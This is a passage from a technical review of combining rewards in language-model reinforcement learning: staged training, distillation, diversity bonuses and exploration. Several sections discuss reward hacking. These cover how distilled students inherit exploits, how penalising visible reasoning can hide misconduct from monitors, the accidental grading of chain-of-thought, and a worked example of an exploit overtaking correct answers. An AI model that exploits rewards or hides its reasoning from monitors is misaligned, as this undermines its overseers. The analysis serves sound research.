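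For harmlessness alone, the researchers used canned refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used the 85th percentile of scores for the original model's responses to the prompt. Neither choice requires the measurements of true quality that constrained RLHF needs. Applying the logarithm with a reference score of zero for every prompt made results worse than no transformation, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Subtracting the reference without the logarithm had no effect.

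Wang and colleagues trained with PPO. GRPO would undo part of their method because it divides by the standard deviation. If a group of two contained the responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, their transformed scores would differ by only 0.009, but GRPO would give them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, the same as it would give a wrong and a right answer.

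## The view that each reward should train separately

Weights, gates and separate normalization address problems that come from adding rewards together. Developers can avoid the sum by training on one reward at a time, so that no reward can outweigh another or get lost in a total within an update. They can also choose a response length, a learning rate and a stopping point for each reward. For example, they could stop training on a preference score once the policy starts to exploit it, and continue training on mathematics.

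When each prompt has its own type of reward, as was largely true in DeepSeek-R1's final stage, few rewards need to be added together. But training on any prompt still changes the same parameters, so an update that improves conversation can make the policy worse at code. Separate training is mainly meant to control this interference. Some developers train on one domain after another, while others train several specialist models and then combine them. A more limited form of separation is to show the grader only part of each response.

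### One domain after another

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained NVIDIA's models in five stages of reinforcement learning, an approach they call Cascade RL. The models first learned to imitate worked answers. The five stages then used, in order, a preference reward model, instructions that a program can check (such as word limits), mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. General domains come before specialised ones so that general habits do not overwrite specialised skills. The table gives the scores of one eight-billion-parameter model after each stage.

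| Latest stage | Conversation (ArenaHard) | Instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 30.2 |
| Preference reward | 89.9 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | 86.3 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 32.4 |
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 68.1 | 32.5 |
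| Programming | 85.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 33.3 |
| Software repair | 85.8 | 83.7 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 38.5 |

The preference stage raised the mathematics and programming scores, although it contained no prompts in either subject. The researchers attribute this to less repetition and rambling. The same stage lowered the instruction score by 20.8 points. Training on instructions more than recovered that loss, but it lowered the conversation score by 3.6 points and the mathematics score by 2.8. None of the last three stages lowered any score in the table by more than 2.3 points.

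Wang and colleagues offer several reasons why the policy forgot so little. The policy writes its own training responses, so old behaviors that still earn reward keep appearing and being reinforced. The rewards also overlap, since concise and accurate answers help in every domain. Forgetting is more likely when two rewards conflict on similar prompts, which is their explanation for the fall in the instruction score. They also kept the domains separate by removing mathematics and competitive programming from the preference stage. In an early experiment that left mathematics in, the AIME 2025 score dropped by 2%.

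The results also depend on the order of the stages. For a related model that can answer with or without written reasoning, training on instructions before preferences gave much worse results. Three months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put instruction training first for a new NVIDIA model. The team had found that instruction training made conversation worse, while their new preference stage hardly affected instruction following. They conclude that no single order is best for every model.

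One explanation is the new reward model, a language model that reasons about two responses before scoring them. Wang and colleagues had predicted that this kind of model might reduce the conflict. However, the new preference stage also ran for only about 30 steps instead of about 800, and it added a KL penalty. Either change could have limited the damage to instruction following.

### Several rewards within one stage

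Even these stages did not run on a single reward. The instruction checker gave full marks to a badly written summary as long as it stayed within the word limit, so training on the checker alone damaged conversation. For the models that always reason before answering, Wang and colleagues added a gated preference score:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat R_i) & \text{if the response follows the instructions} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

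Here $\hat R_i$ is the preference score after normalization within the group, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A compliant response with an average preference score gets a reward of 1.5, and one that breaks an instruction gets 0. Without the preference score, the instruction-following stage would have undone more of what the previous stage trained.

In mathematics, a response earned −1 if its reasoning slipped into another language. When the researchers used the same penalty in the programming stage, programming performance fell. A correct program with some Chinese in its reasoning would earn −1, while a wrong program with reasoning entirely in English would earn 0. In a group with only these two kinds of response, GRPO would reinforce the wrong program. The researchers consider this the likely cause, and they changed the penalty to a reward of 0. Both kinds of response then earn 0,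 so the group gives no learning signal.

### Choosing when to stop

Separate stages let a developer stop training on one reward without stopping the others. Yang and colleagues ended a stage on long documents after about 30 steps because response length then started to grow rapidly. But to choose well when to stop, a developer needs a measure of quality that the policy has not learned to exploit.

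In a *Nemotron-Cascade* experiment with a small preference reward model, the policy tended to earn higher scores by writing longer responses, and training eventually collapsed. Limiting the reward to between −1 and 1 moved the best checkpoint before collapse from step 550 to step 950. The best checkpoint's ArenaHard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but its style-corrected score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. The fall may be due to chance, but a developer would choose a different run depending on which score they used.

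Stopping also doesn't remove what the policy has already learned. A behavior from an early stage persists unless a later reward discourages it or an unrelated update happens to erase it. The developer would have to return to an earlier checkpoint to be sure of removing it.

### The case for one joint stage

A joint stage trains on prompts from every domain until the end. If the policy starts to lose a skill, the rewards on prompts that test that skill continue to correct it. With sequential stages, the policy may lose a skill after that skill's stage ends, because later rewards may not measure it.

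Yang and colleagues found that careful ordering reduced forgetting but did "not fully eliminate capability drift" as they added more kinds of training. Checkable rewards often shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its performance in mathematics, and preference training could weaken instruction following. Their pipeline also includes a joint stage with about 55% multiple-choice questions in science and technology, 30% tool use and 15% structured output. They combined these domains because the mixture caused no declines across their benchmarks, and because the responses are similar in length and take similar time to check. However, adding other domains to the stage on long documents hurt unrelated benchmarks, so the effect of mixing depends on which domains are combined.

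*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a larger joint stage. It uses roughly 100,000 prompts covering mathematics, coding, instructions and general conversation, with rewards from both checks and language-model judges. For the seven-billion-parameter model, 13 of 17 benchmark scores rose between the start and end of reinforcement learning. IFEval rose from 75.9 to 88.2, and AlpacaEval, which measures the quality of conversation, rose from 50.6 to 52.1. The largest decline was 3 points, on AIME 2024.

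Joint training therefore improved instruction following without the loss in conversational ability that NVIDIA saw in its instruction stage, but the comparison is loose because the models, data and conversation benchmarks differ. Nemotron-Cascade 2 outperformed Nemotron-3-Nano, a model built on the same base, on nearly all benchmarks, and Yang and colleagues credit their training pipeline. But the two models also learned from different imitation data, so the gain may not come from training in stages. A fair test would train the same starting model on the same prompts and rewards, once in stages and once jointly.

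The Olmo researchers also report that mixing domains can prevent overoptimization, which is training past the point where higher reward means better quality. Mixed training produced lower rewards during the run but did not lower later benchmark scores. Some of the extra reward from single-domain training therefore brought no measurable gain in skill.

Mixing may work because updates for other domains weaken habits that help with only one reward. But if four domains share a batch equally, each supplies only a quarter of the prompts in every update. Mixing could therefore work simply by training less on each reward, as a shorter separate stage would. Comparing runs with equal numbers of prompts from the domain in question would distinguish the two explanations.

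### Combining specialists

Training a separate copy of the model on each reward prevents one domain's updates from erasing another's skills during that training. The difficulty moves to the point where the developer combines the copies. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed averaging their parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i = 1$$

where $\theta_i$ contains the parameters of the copy trained on reward $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is its share of the average. The developer can change the shares without training again, for instance to reduce the influence of a copy that turned out to exploit its reward. The researchers concluded that the method efficiently finds Pareto-optimal models, meaning models that cannot improve on one reward without losing on another. They also argued that it can reduce the harm from badly specified rewards.

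However, averaging two models' parameters does not average their behaviour, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. The average of two capable models can perform poorly if their parameters have moved far apart. Developers still average models that were trained in similar ways. The Olmo researchers, for example, averaged two versions of their model that they had trained to imitate the same data at different learning rates.

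Distillation instead combines the specialists by training another model to match their output probabilities. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with several teachers. The company trained specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, web search and safety, each with its own rewards. A single student then wrote responses to prompts from all these areas and learned from the specialist in each prompt's area. The method is called on-policy distillation because the student learns from its own responses.

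The teacher gives feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole response. For token $y_t$, the advantage is

$$\hat A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is log 3 = 1.10, and the token becomes more likely. If the two probabilities are the other way round, the advantage is −1.10. Once they agree, it is zero.

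Xiaomi's aim was to avoid what it calls the see-saw effect, where improving one skill weakens another. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Student before distillation | Best teacher | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
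| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student beat the best teacher on eight of the twelve benchmarks. But in web search it gained only 2.9 of a possible 9.2 points, and in creative writing it lost 3.9. No teacher had done better at creative writing than the student's starting version, so distillation made the student worse than it was before. These results contradict Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain.

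Yang and colleagues used distillation partway through their sequence of training stages to recover skills the model had lost. The mathematics teacher was the model before any reinforcement learning. Another teacher had trained on preferences, and a third came from the earlier instruction and joint stages. After 52 steps of distillation, the student scored 85.5 on the hard prompts of ArenaHard's second version, while training directly on preferences reached 81.7 after 100 steps and 80.7 after 160. The 52 steps don't include those needed to train the preference teacher.

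Other developers have adopted similar methods. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers, and every such system has to handle conflicts between teachers. In *Micius-Flash* (2026), four specialists avoid direct conflict because only one of them supervises each response, but what they teach can still interfere in the student's parameters. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a safeguard in MiMo-V2.5, a later Xiaomi model, in which a frozen copy of the student acts as the teacher on prompts where the specialists would push the student into unfamiliar territory.

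### Whether the student inherits exploits

The distillation formula's only measure of quality is the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a counselling specialist begins 60% of its replies with "Okay", as the policy that Baldo and colleagues trained on a reward model alone did. If the student uses this opening 1% of the time, the opening's first token receives an advantage of log 60 = 4.09. Distillation therefore makes the opening more common until the student uses it as often as the teacher, even though the flawed reward model is no longer involved.

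An exploit that the student never samples may not pass to it from the teacher, because Xiaomi's formula applies only to tokens the student sampled. Micius-Flash's training loss offers less protection because it compares the student with the teacher on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, whether or not the student sampled them. An exploit that starts with one of those tokens can therefore pass to a student that has never tried it.

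Developers can reduce the risk by choosing teachers carefully. Yang and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best validation score in each area, which would exclude a specialist whose exploits had lowered that score, but not one whose exploits also worked on the validation benchmark. The MiMo report compares the teachers and student only on capability benchmarks, so it doesn't establish how many of a specialist's exploits the student inherits.

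By default, Xiaomi also adds an ordinary reward to the teacher's signal:

$$\hat A_t^{\text{total}} = \hat A_t + \alpha\,\hat A^{\text{outcome}}$$

where $\hat A^{\text{outcome}}$ is the advantage from a reward for the whole response and $\alpha$ is its weight. This lets the student improve on its teacher, but it also brings back the sum that separate training was meant to avoid. Suppose the teacher gives a token half the student's probability, for an advantage of −0.69. If the response has an outcome advantage of 1.73 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the total is 0.17. The student then learns to use the token more often despite the teacher's signal. This helps if the reward has identified a better answer, and does harm if the response has exploited the reward.

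### Showing the grader only the answer

Developers can also separate rewards by limiting which part of a response a grader receives. Like DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model, the reward model in NVIDIA's preference stage received only the final answer, without the reasoning that preceded it. The policy therefore could not raise its score by making its reasoning look persuasive.

Keeping graders away from the reasoning also helps people who monitor it for deception or other misconduct. A penalty on visible reasoning can hide misconduct, because the policy can avoid the penalty by carrying out its plan without writing it down.

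OpenAI broke this separation by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, some training runs for recent OpenAI models exposed the reasoning to graders whose scores fed into the reward. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines the term as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, and reports that reinforcement learning at current scales did not appear to reduce it meaningfully. That finding concerns reinforcement learning in general, so it doesn't show that direct penalties on reasoning are safe.

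A grader that sees only the answer still influences the reasoning, because a high score for the answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. NVIDIA's separation also had exceptions. The language penalty applied to the reasoning, and when a response ended before the reasoning was complete, the reward model scored the whole unfinished text. These scores were usually low, which trained the policy to reason more briefly.

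## Does a second reward widen or narrow what the policy tries?

GRPO learns only from responses the policy samples, so a reward that changes the sampling also changes what the policy can learn in the next step. A second reward can provide a learning signal where the first gives none. It can also pull the policy towards short, typical or easily rewarded answers before the policy has found solutions to the harder problems.

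### A signal does not guarantee variety

When every rollout in a group passes the check, or every one fails, a continuous score still ranks them. HERO uses this ranking to get a training signal from such groups. If all the answers are wrong, the policy moves towards the highest-scoring ones, which helps if they are closer to a correct answer but otherwise only replaces some wrong answers with others.

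If all the sampled answers to a problem are correct, a correctness check alone gives them the same reward, so GRPO doesn't change the policy and several correct methods can stay in use. With a preference score added, GRPO makes the correct answers with below-average scores less likely, and the policy loses variety on a problem it had already solved.

A reward that is easy to earn can also make the attempts that could earn a harder one rarer. This may have happened when accuracy fell early in Liu and colleagues' runs with a length limit. Suppose a problem takes more than 4,000 tokens to solve, and the policy succeeds in 20% of the attempts that run that long. If 90% of its attempts are long, a group of 16 has a 96% chance of containing a correct answer. If only 5% are long, the chance drops to 15%, so most groups contain no correct answer for the correctness reward to reinforce.

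### Preference scores and typical answers

A preference score can narrow what the policy tries even when it reflects human judgement accurately. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model trained on such comparisons gives conventional answers higher scores, and more data does not remove the tendency.

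The KL penalty adds a second bias. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer 80% of the time and an unusual one 20%, and people prefer the plain one in 60% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry scores then differ by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The optimal policy gives the plain answer 86% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.6% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, even though people prefer it in only 60% of comparisons. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse and shows that the bias remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

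Most measurements of trained models show a loss of variety, but they point to different training stages as the cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes the loss to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. After DPO, between 40% and 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark got answers that all had essentially the same meaning. Imitation training had preserved the variety.

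*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found large losses of diversity before reinforcement learning. It followed two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and compared the meanings of their responses on 15 tasks. Imitation removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think line and 38% in the Instruct line. DPO then removed more from Instruct than from Think, which had less left. DPO slightly increased diversity on a few mathematics and coding tasks.

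These studies concern preference training as a separate stage, so they don't measure what happens when a developer adds a preference score to a check. The closest evidence on reward models comes from Baldo and colleagues, whose policy put the word "galactic" into almost every story. Variety isn't always lost, though, because *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports models whose outputs are more varied than their target, depending on the model and dataset.

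### DIVER: a bonus for unusual correct answers

A developer can also reward variety directly. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2025) introduced DIVER, a method that gives a bonus to responses that differ from the others in their group. It measures the difference in either of two ways.

Textual diversity uses BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share. For a response $o_i$ in a group of $G$, it is

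$$\mathrm{TD}(o_i) = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \big(1 - \mathrm{BLEU}(o_i, o_j)\big)$$

Equational diversity is the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response in the group. A solution with five formulas, two of them unique, scores 0.4. Neither measure needs another model, and DIVER took only about 5% more training time than GRPO. But a response can score well by rewording a familiar solution or adding irrelevant formulas. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) separates such surface variety from different approaches to a problem.

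If $d_i$ is the diversity score and $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the new reward is

$$r_i' = r_i + \lambda\, r_i \min(d_i, \sigma)$$

The researchers set the cap $\sigma$ to 0.65 and the weight $\lambda$ to 0.1, so the bonus never exceeds 0.065. They reduce $\lambda$ during training so that the policy explores early and later concentrates on what works.

Wrong answers receive no bonus because variety is much easier to achieve than correctness. When the bonus went to all responses or only to wrong ones, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth but did not restore accuracy.

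The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 350 steps with groups of eight. The comparison run used GRPO with a looser clipping rule that lets rare tokens gain probability faster. The results, in per cent, include averages for DIVER with both diversity measures combined:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | DIVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six mathematics tests | 26.7 | 40.7 | 43.1 |
| Average of three tests in other subjects | 27.3 | 55.2 | 58.8 |
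| AIME 2025, pass@32 | 30.0 | 42.2 | 48.9 |
| AIME 2024, pass@1024 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025, pass@1024 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 76.7 |

DIVER widened the range of problems the policy could solve without lowering single-attempt accuracy. The advantage at 1,024 attempts is small in absolute terms: DIVER solved two or three more problems than GRPO on each of these 30-problem AIME tests. On AIME 2024, GRPO solved one fewer problem than the base model, although Hu and colleagues write that all the reinforcement learning methods improved substantially on it.

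A separate experiment kept the reward unchanged. For each prompt, the policy generated twice as many responses as usual, and the researchers trained one model on the more varied half and another on the less varied half. The model trained on the more varied half scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects. During training, its share of prompts on which every response failed was also 3.1 percentage points lower. Variety therefore seems useful even without DIVER's larger rewards.

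Based on the formulas, the bonus appears to act mainly on prompts the policy has already solved. Suppose two of four answers are correct, with diversity scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Their advantages are 1.04 and 0.96, so the bonus has little effect. If all four are correct and have scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then strongly discourages the least diverse answer, even though it is correct. As with HERO's $\alpha$, reducing $\lambda$ does not weaken this effect. If every answer in a group is wrong, the bonus is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

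### What the shaping theorem protects

Hu and colleagues present the bonus as potential-based reward shaping, for which Ng, Harada and Russell proved a guarantee in 1999. Rewards for intermediate steps can change which behaviour earns the most overall, as the targets did in CoastRunners. The theorem describes a form of shaping that cannot. It assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

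$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Over a response of $T$ tokens, the payments add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). If every finished response has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on the prompt. The total for every response to that prompt therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best response stays the best. With $\gamma = 1$, the shaping rewards around a loop also add up to zero, so an agent gains nothing from them by going in circles.

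Shaping is meant to change the path that training takes towards the best policy, and the theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same. Suppose the potentials during a three-step response are 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 0. The shaping rewards are then 0.3, 0.5 and −0.8. They sum to zero, but an algorithm that credits individual steps may reinforce the first two before it learns about the penalty on the third, which changes the responses the policy samples next. A run of a few hundred training steps normally ends well short of the best policy, so shaping can affect where it ends.

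DIVER doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition. The potential of a finished response is its diversity score, so summing the shaping rewards leaves the term $\gamma^T d_i$, which differs between responses. That score also depends on the other rollouts in the group, so it isn't a fixed property of a state. When two correct answers get the same original reward, the more unusual one gets a higher reward under DIVER. So Hu and colleagues' claim that the optimal policies stay the same does not hold.

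Because the bonus is small and only correct answers receive it, no wrong answer can outscore a correct one. A bonus that met the theorem's condition would have no effect here, because it would add the same amount to every rollout in a group and GRPO subtracts the group mean.

### What a check does on its own

The effect of a second reward is hard to judge without knowing what the first does alone. A correctness check gives the same reward to every correct answer, which *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies as a source of lost diversity. Once the policy has one correct method, the reward gives it no incentive to keep a second.

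Rewarding two correct methods equally does not keep the balance between them stable. Suppose a policy uses one correct method 60% of the time and another 30%, and fails in the remaining 10%. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and failures earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.9. In the simplest model, each of the three options has an adjustable score that determines its probability. The average update to a score is proportional to the option's probability times the gap between its reward and the mean. With a learning rate of 1, the common method's score rises by 0.06 and the rarer one's by 0.03, which widens the gap between their probabilities.

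Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that this process eventually destroys accuracy too. They define a strategy as a set of responses that training updates affect in the same way. If $U_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of response $i$, then $U_i^\top U_j$ measures how much reinforcing response $j$ also reinforces response $i$. On MATH-500 problems, this value was much higher for pairs of solutions that used the same recognisable method than for pairs that used different ones.

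One theorem shows that, under assumptions about learning rate and response length, GRPO and two of its variants will probably concentrate almost all probability for a prompt on a single strategy. Two other theorems show that useful accuracy requires a minimum number of strategies and that a KL penalty of fixed strength cannot always prevent the concentration. In experiments with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy rose and then fell abruptly under five training recipes, including two that penalized moving away from a reference.

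Huang and colleagues also propose a warning signal:

$$\mathrm{MEI} = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{G} v_i \big\rVert^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} \lVert v_i \rVert^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability with respect to the network's output scores. The index is about 1 when the responses are unrelated and equals $G$ when all their gradients are identical. In the GRPO run, the index passed the alarm level of 1.013 well before accuracy collapsed.

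Mesh Learning gives the policy four suggested methods for each training problem and penalises any method that grows faster than the others. Qwen3-4B scored 13.3% on AIME 2026 before training, 43.3% after GRPO and 56.7% after Mesh Learning. GRPO with the suggestions but no balancing penalty also scored 43.3%, so the gain came from balancing the methods. With 128 attempts, Mesh Learning's advantage on this test was 32.6 points.

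The check may not be the only cause of the collapse, because the runs also had a second reward of 0.1 for wrong answers in the required format. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO can reinforce a properly formatted one as strongly as it would a correct answer in another group. The policy may therefore learn to put wrong answers in the required format on its hardest problems. Repeating the runs without the format reward would show how much it contributed.

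It is also unclear why a policy that loses strategies should become less accurate, since one reliable method is enough to solve a problem. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) describe a case where concentration helped. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with 11 numbers written as arbitrary symbols. Evaluation problems ask for the result of several operations on a known number, and inversion problems give the result and ask for the starting number. A model can reason forward through the operations, which suits evaluation, or backward by undoing them, which suits inversion.

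The researchers first taught separate copies of the model to reason backward, forward or both ways on problems with two to five steps. They then trained the copies with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The table shows percentage accuracy on problems with six to nine steps.

| Taught method | Training | Inversion | Evaluation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | Imitation only | 38.9 | 11.9 | 24.5 |
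| Backward | GRPO, 6–9 steps | 96.0 | 11.6 | 50.8 |
| Forward | Imitation only | 10.7 | 97.1 | 57.0 |
| Forward | GRPO, 6–9 steps | 11.0 | 99.3 | 58.3 |
| Both | Imitation only | 27.1 | 64.3 | 47.0 |
| Both | GRPO, 2–5 steps | 32.2 | 91.5 | 60.0 |
| Both | GRPO, 6–9 steps | 94.1 | 97.1 | 95.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model that knew both methods chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps of training, it learned to match the method to the problem, which the researchers call strategy selection. It then became better at carrying out each method, but only when training included harder problems. The policy tried fewer methods on each problem than before, yet it solved almost all the problems.

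The models with one method never discovered the other, and their scores on problems that needed it stayed near 9%, the rate expected from guessing among 11 symbols. Training on combinations of problems gave a similar result. The model learned to solve chains of three to five parts if it had imitated chains of two, but made no progress if it had seen none. A policy can therefore safely concentrate on one method per problem only if it already has the method that each problem needs.

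### Can training reach solutions that the starting model could not?

Researchers disagree about whether this limit applies generally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* concluded that trained models stay within what their base models can produce given enough attempts. In October 2026, Yang tested a similar claim in *What Outcome RL Buys* by comparing each of 20 released models with the reasoning model it started from.

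Yang splits the change in accuracy into three parts. Finishing is the gain from answering before the token limit, and reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach covers problems that the starting model fails in all eight attempts despite finishing each time:

$$\text{reach} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{q \in U} p_{\mathrm{RL}}(q) - \sum_{q \in U'} p_{\mathrm{base}}(q)\Big)$$

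where $U$ contains the problems that the starting model fails in this way, $U'$ those that the trained model fails, and $p(q)$ is each model's success rate on problem $q$. The second sum corrects for luck. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time still fails eight times in a row with a probability of 43%.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. At token limits of 4,000 and 8,000, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. With up to 64,000 tokens, the starting models outperformed the trained models on the problems where training had seemed to help most at 4,000. Of the 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five (3.5%) still counted as such after Yang sampled again or read the solutions.

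*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B tended to help more on problems where the model had often failed to give a final answer, though the correlation was only 0.26. Finishing more answers within the token limit may also explain some of Mesh Learning's success, since its tests limited Qwen3-4B to 8,192 tokens.

The best evidence for new solutions comes from an artificial task. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only well-formed steps that end in the right letter. Because they knew every rule, they could check every step. The harder problems took too many single-rule steps to fit into 256 tokens.

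On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into one step. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could turn "bae" directly into "a". These combined steps became more common than single-rule steps after about 12,500 iterations, so a shorter run might not have shown the change.

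Imitating only the successful rollouts improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. A successful rollout can contain an invalid shortcut that happened to be harmless, and imitation teaches the model to repeat it. GRPO also learns from failed rollouts, where these shortcuts are more common, so it makes the model less likely to use them. In a test on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO found short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training.

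The two results conflict less than they appear to. The letter-rewriting model already knew the rules but ran out of tokens, so by Yang's method, much of its gain would probably count as finishing more answers within the token limit. Abdulsalam and colleagues count the gain as a new strategy because the model had never seen the steps combined. Both descriptions are reasonable, but neither shows that a model learned a new rule.

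A solution that doesn't appear in 1,024 attempts may still be possible. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million responses during training. If a useful method appears once in 100,000 responses, training on that scale would produce it about 53 times, while a test with 1,024 attempts would have only a 1% chance of finding it. Reinforcement learning can make a very rare response common, as long as its probability isn't zero.

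The result also depends on how much training the starting model has had. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model partway through its initial training, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All of Yang's models had already learned from worked reasoning, which leaves less for reinforcement learning to add. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that the question may have no single answer for every starting model. The evidence so far is stronger for gains from combining and shortening known steps than for the discovery of unfamiliar methods.

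### The effect of each reward type

Pass@k can rise while variety falls, as happened in *Select and Improve* when the model settled on one suitable method per problem. Whether a reward appears to widen or narrow what the policy tries therefore depends on which measure is used.

| Reward | Effect | Measure | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | Wider with 32 attempts, no clear change with 1,024 | Pass@k on AIME | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
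| Check alone | Narrower | Methods tried per problem | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| Check, after imitation and DPO | Wider in meaning on most tasks, narrower in wording | Similarity of responses | Think line |
| Preference training (DPO) | Narrower on most tasks | Similarity of responses | Think and Instruct lines |
| Length limit | Narrower | Share of responses above 4,000 tokens | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B |
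| Bonus for varied correct answers | Wider | Pass@32 and pass@1024 on AIME | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |

HERO's accuracy gains do not show whether its preference score widened exploration, because a policy can become more accurate on a single attempt while its answers become less varied. Rubric rewards could also either widen or narrow exploration. Partial credit gives the policy a signal when every answer is wrong, but a grader that favours one style of answer could narrow what the policy tries, as a preference model can.

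## Does more exploration find more exploits?

A policy that tries more kinds of response is more likely to find an exploit, but also more likely to find a correct solution. Whether reward hacking increases depends on which of the two then becomes more common.

Suppose a policy answers a prompt correctly 4% of the time, uses an exploit 1% of the time and makes plain errors in the other 95%. The check pays 1 for both the correct answer and the exploit, and a preference score adds 0.2 to the exploit because it looks more polished. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the exploit and the correct answer end up in the ratio

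$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{exploit})}{\pi^*(\text{correct})} = \frac{0.01}{0.04}\, e^{0.2/\beta}$$

| $\beta$ | Correct | Exploit | Plain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 3.0% | 87.0% |
| 0.2 | 54.4% | 36.9% | 8.7% |
| 0.1 | 35.1% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.05 | 6.8% | 93.2% | 0.0% |

The exploit overtakes the correct answer once $\beta$ falls below 0.2 / ln 4 = 0.144. This threshold rises to 0.289 if the exploit starts at 2%, and drops to 0.054 if it starts at 0.1%. Doubling the starting shares of both the correct answer and the exploit doesn't change the threshold, because only their ratio matters.

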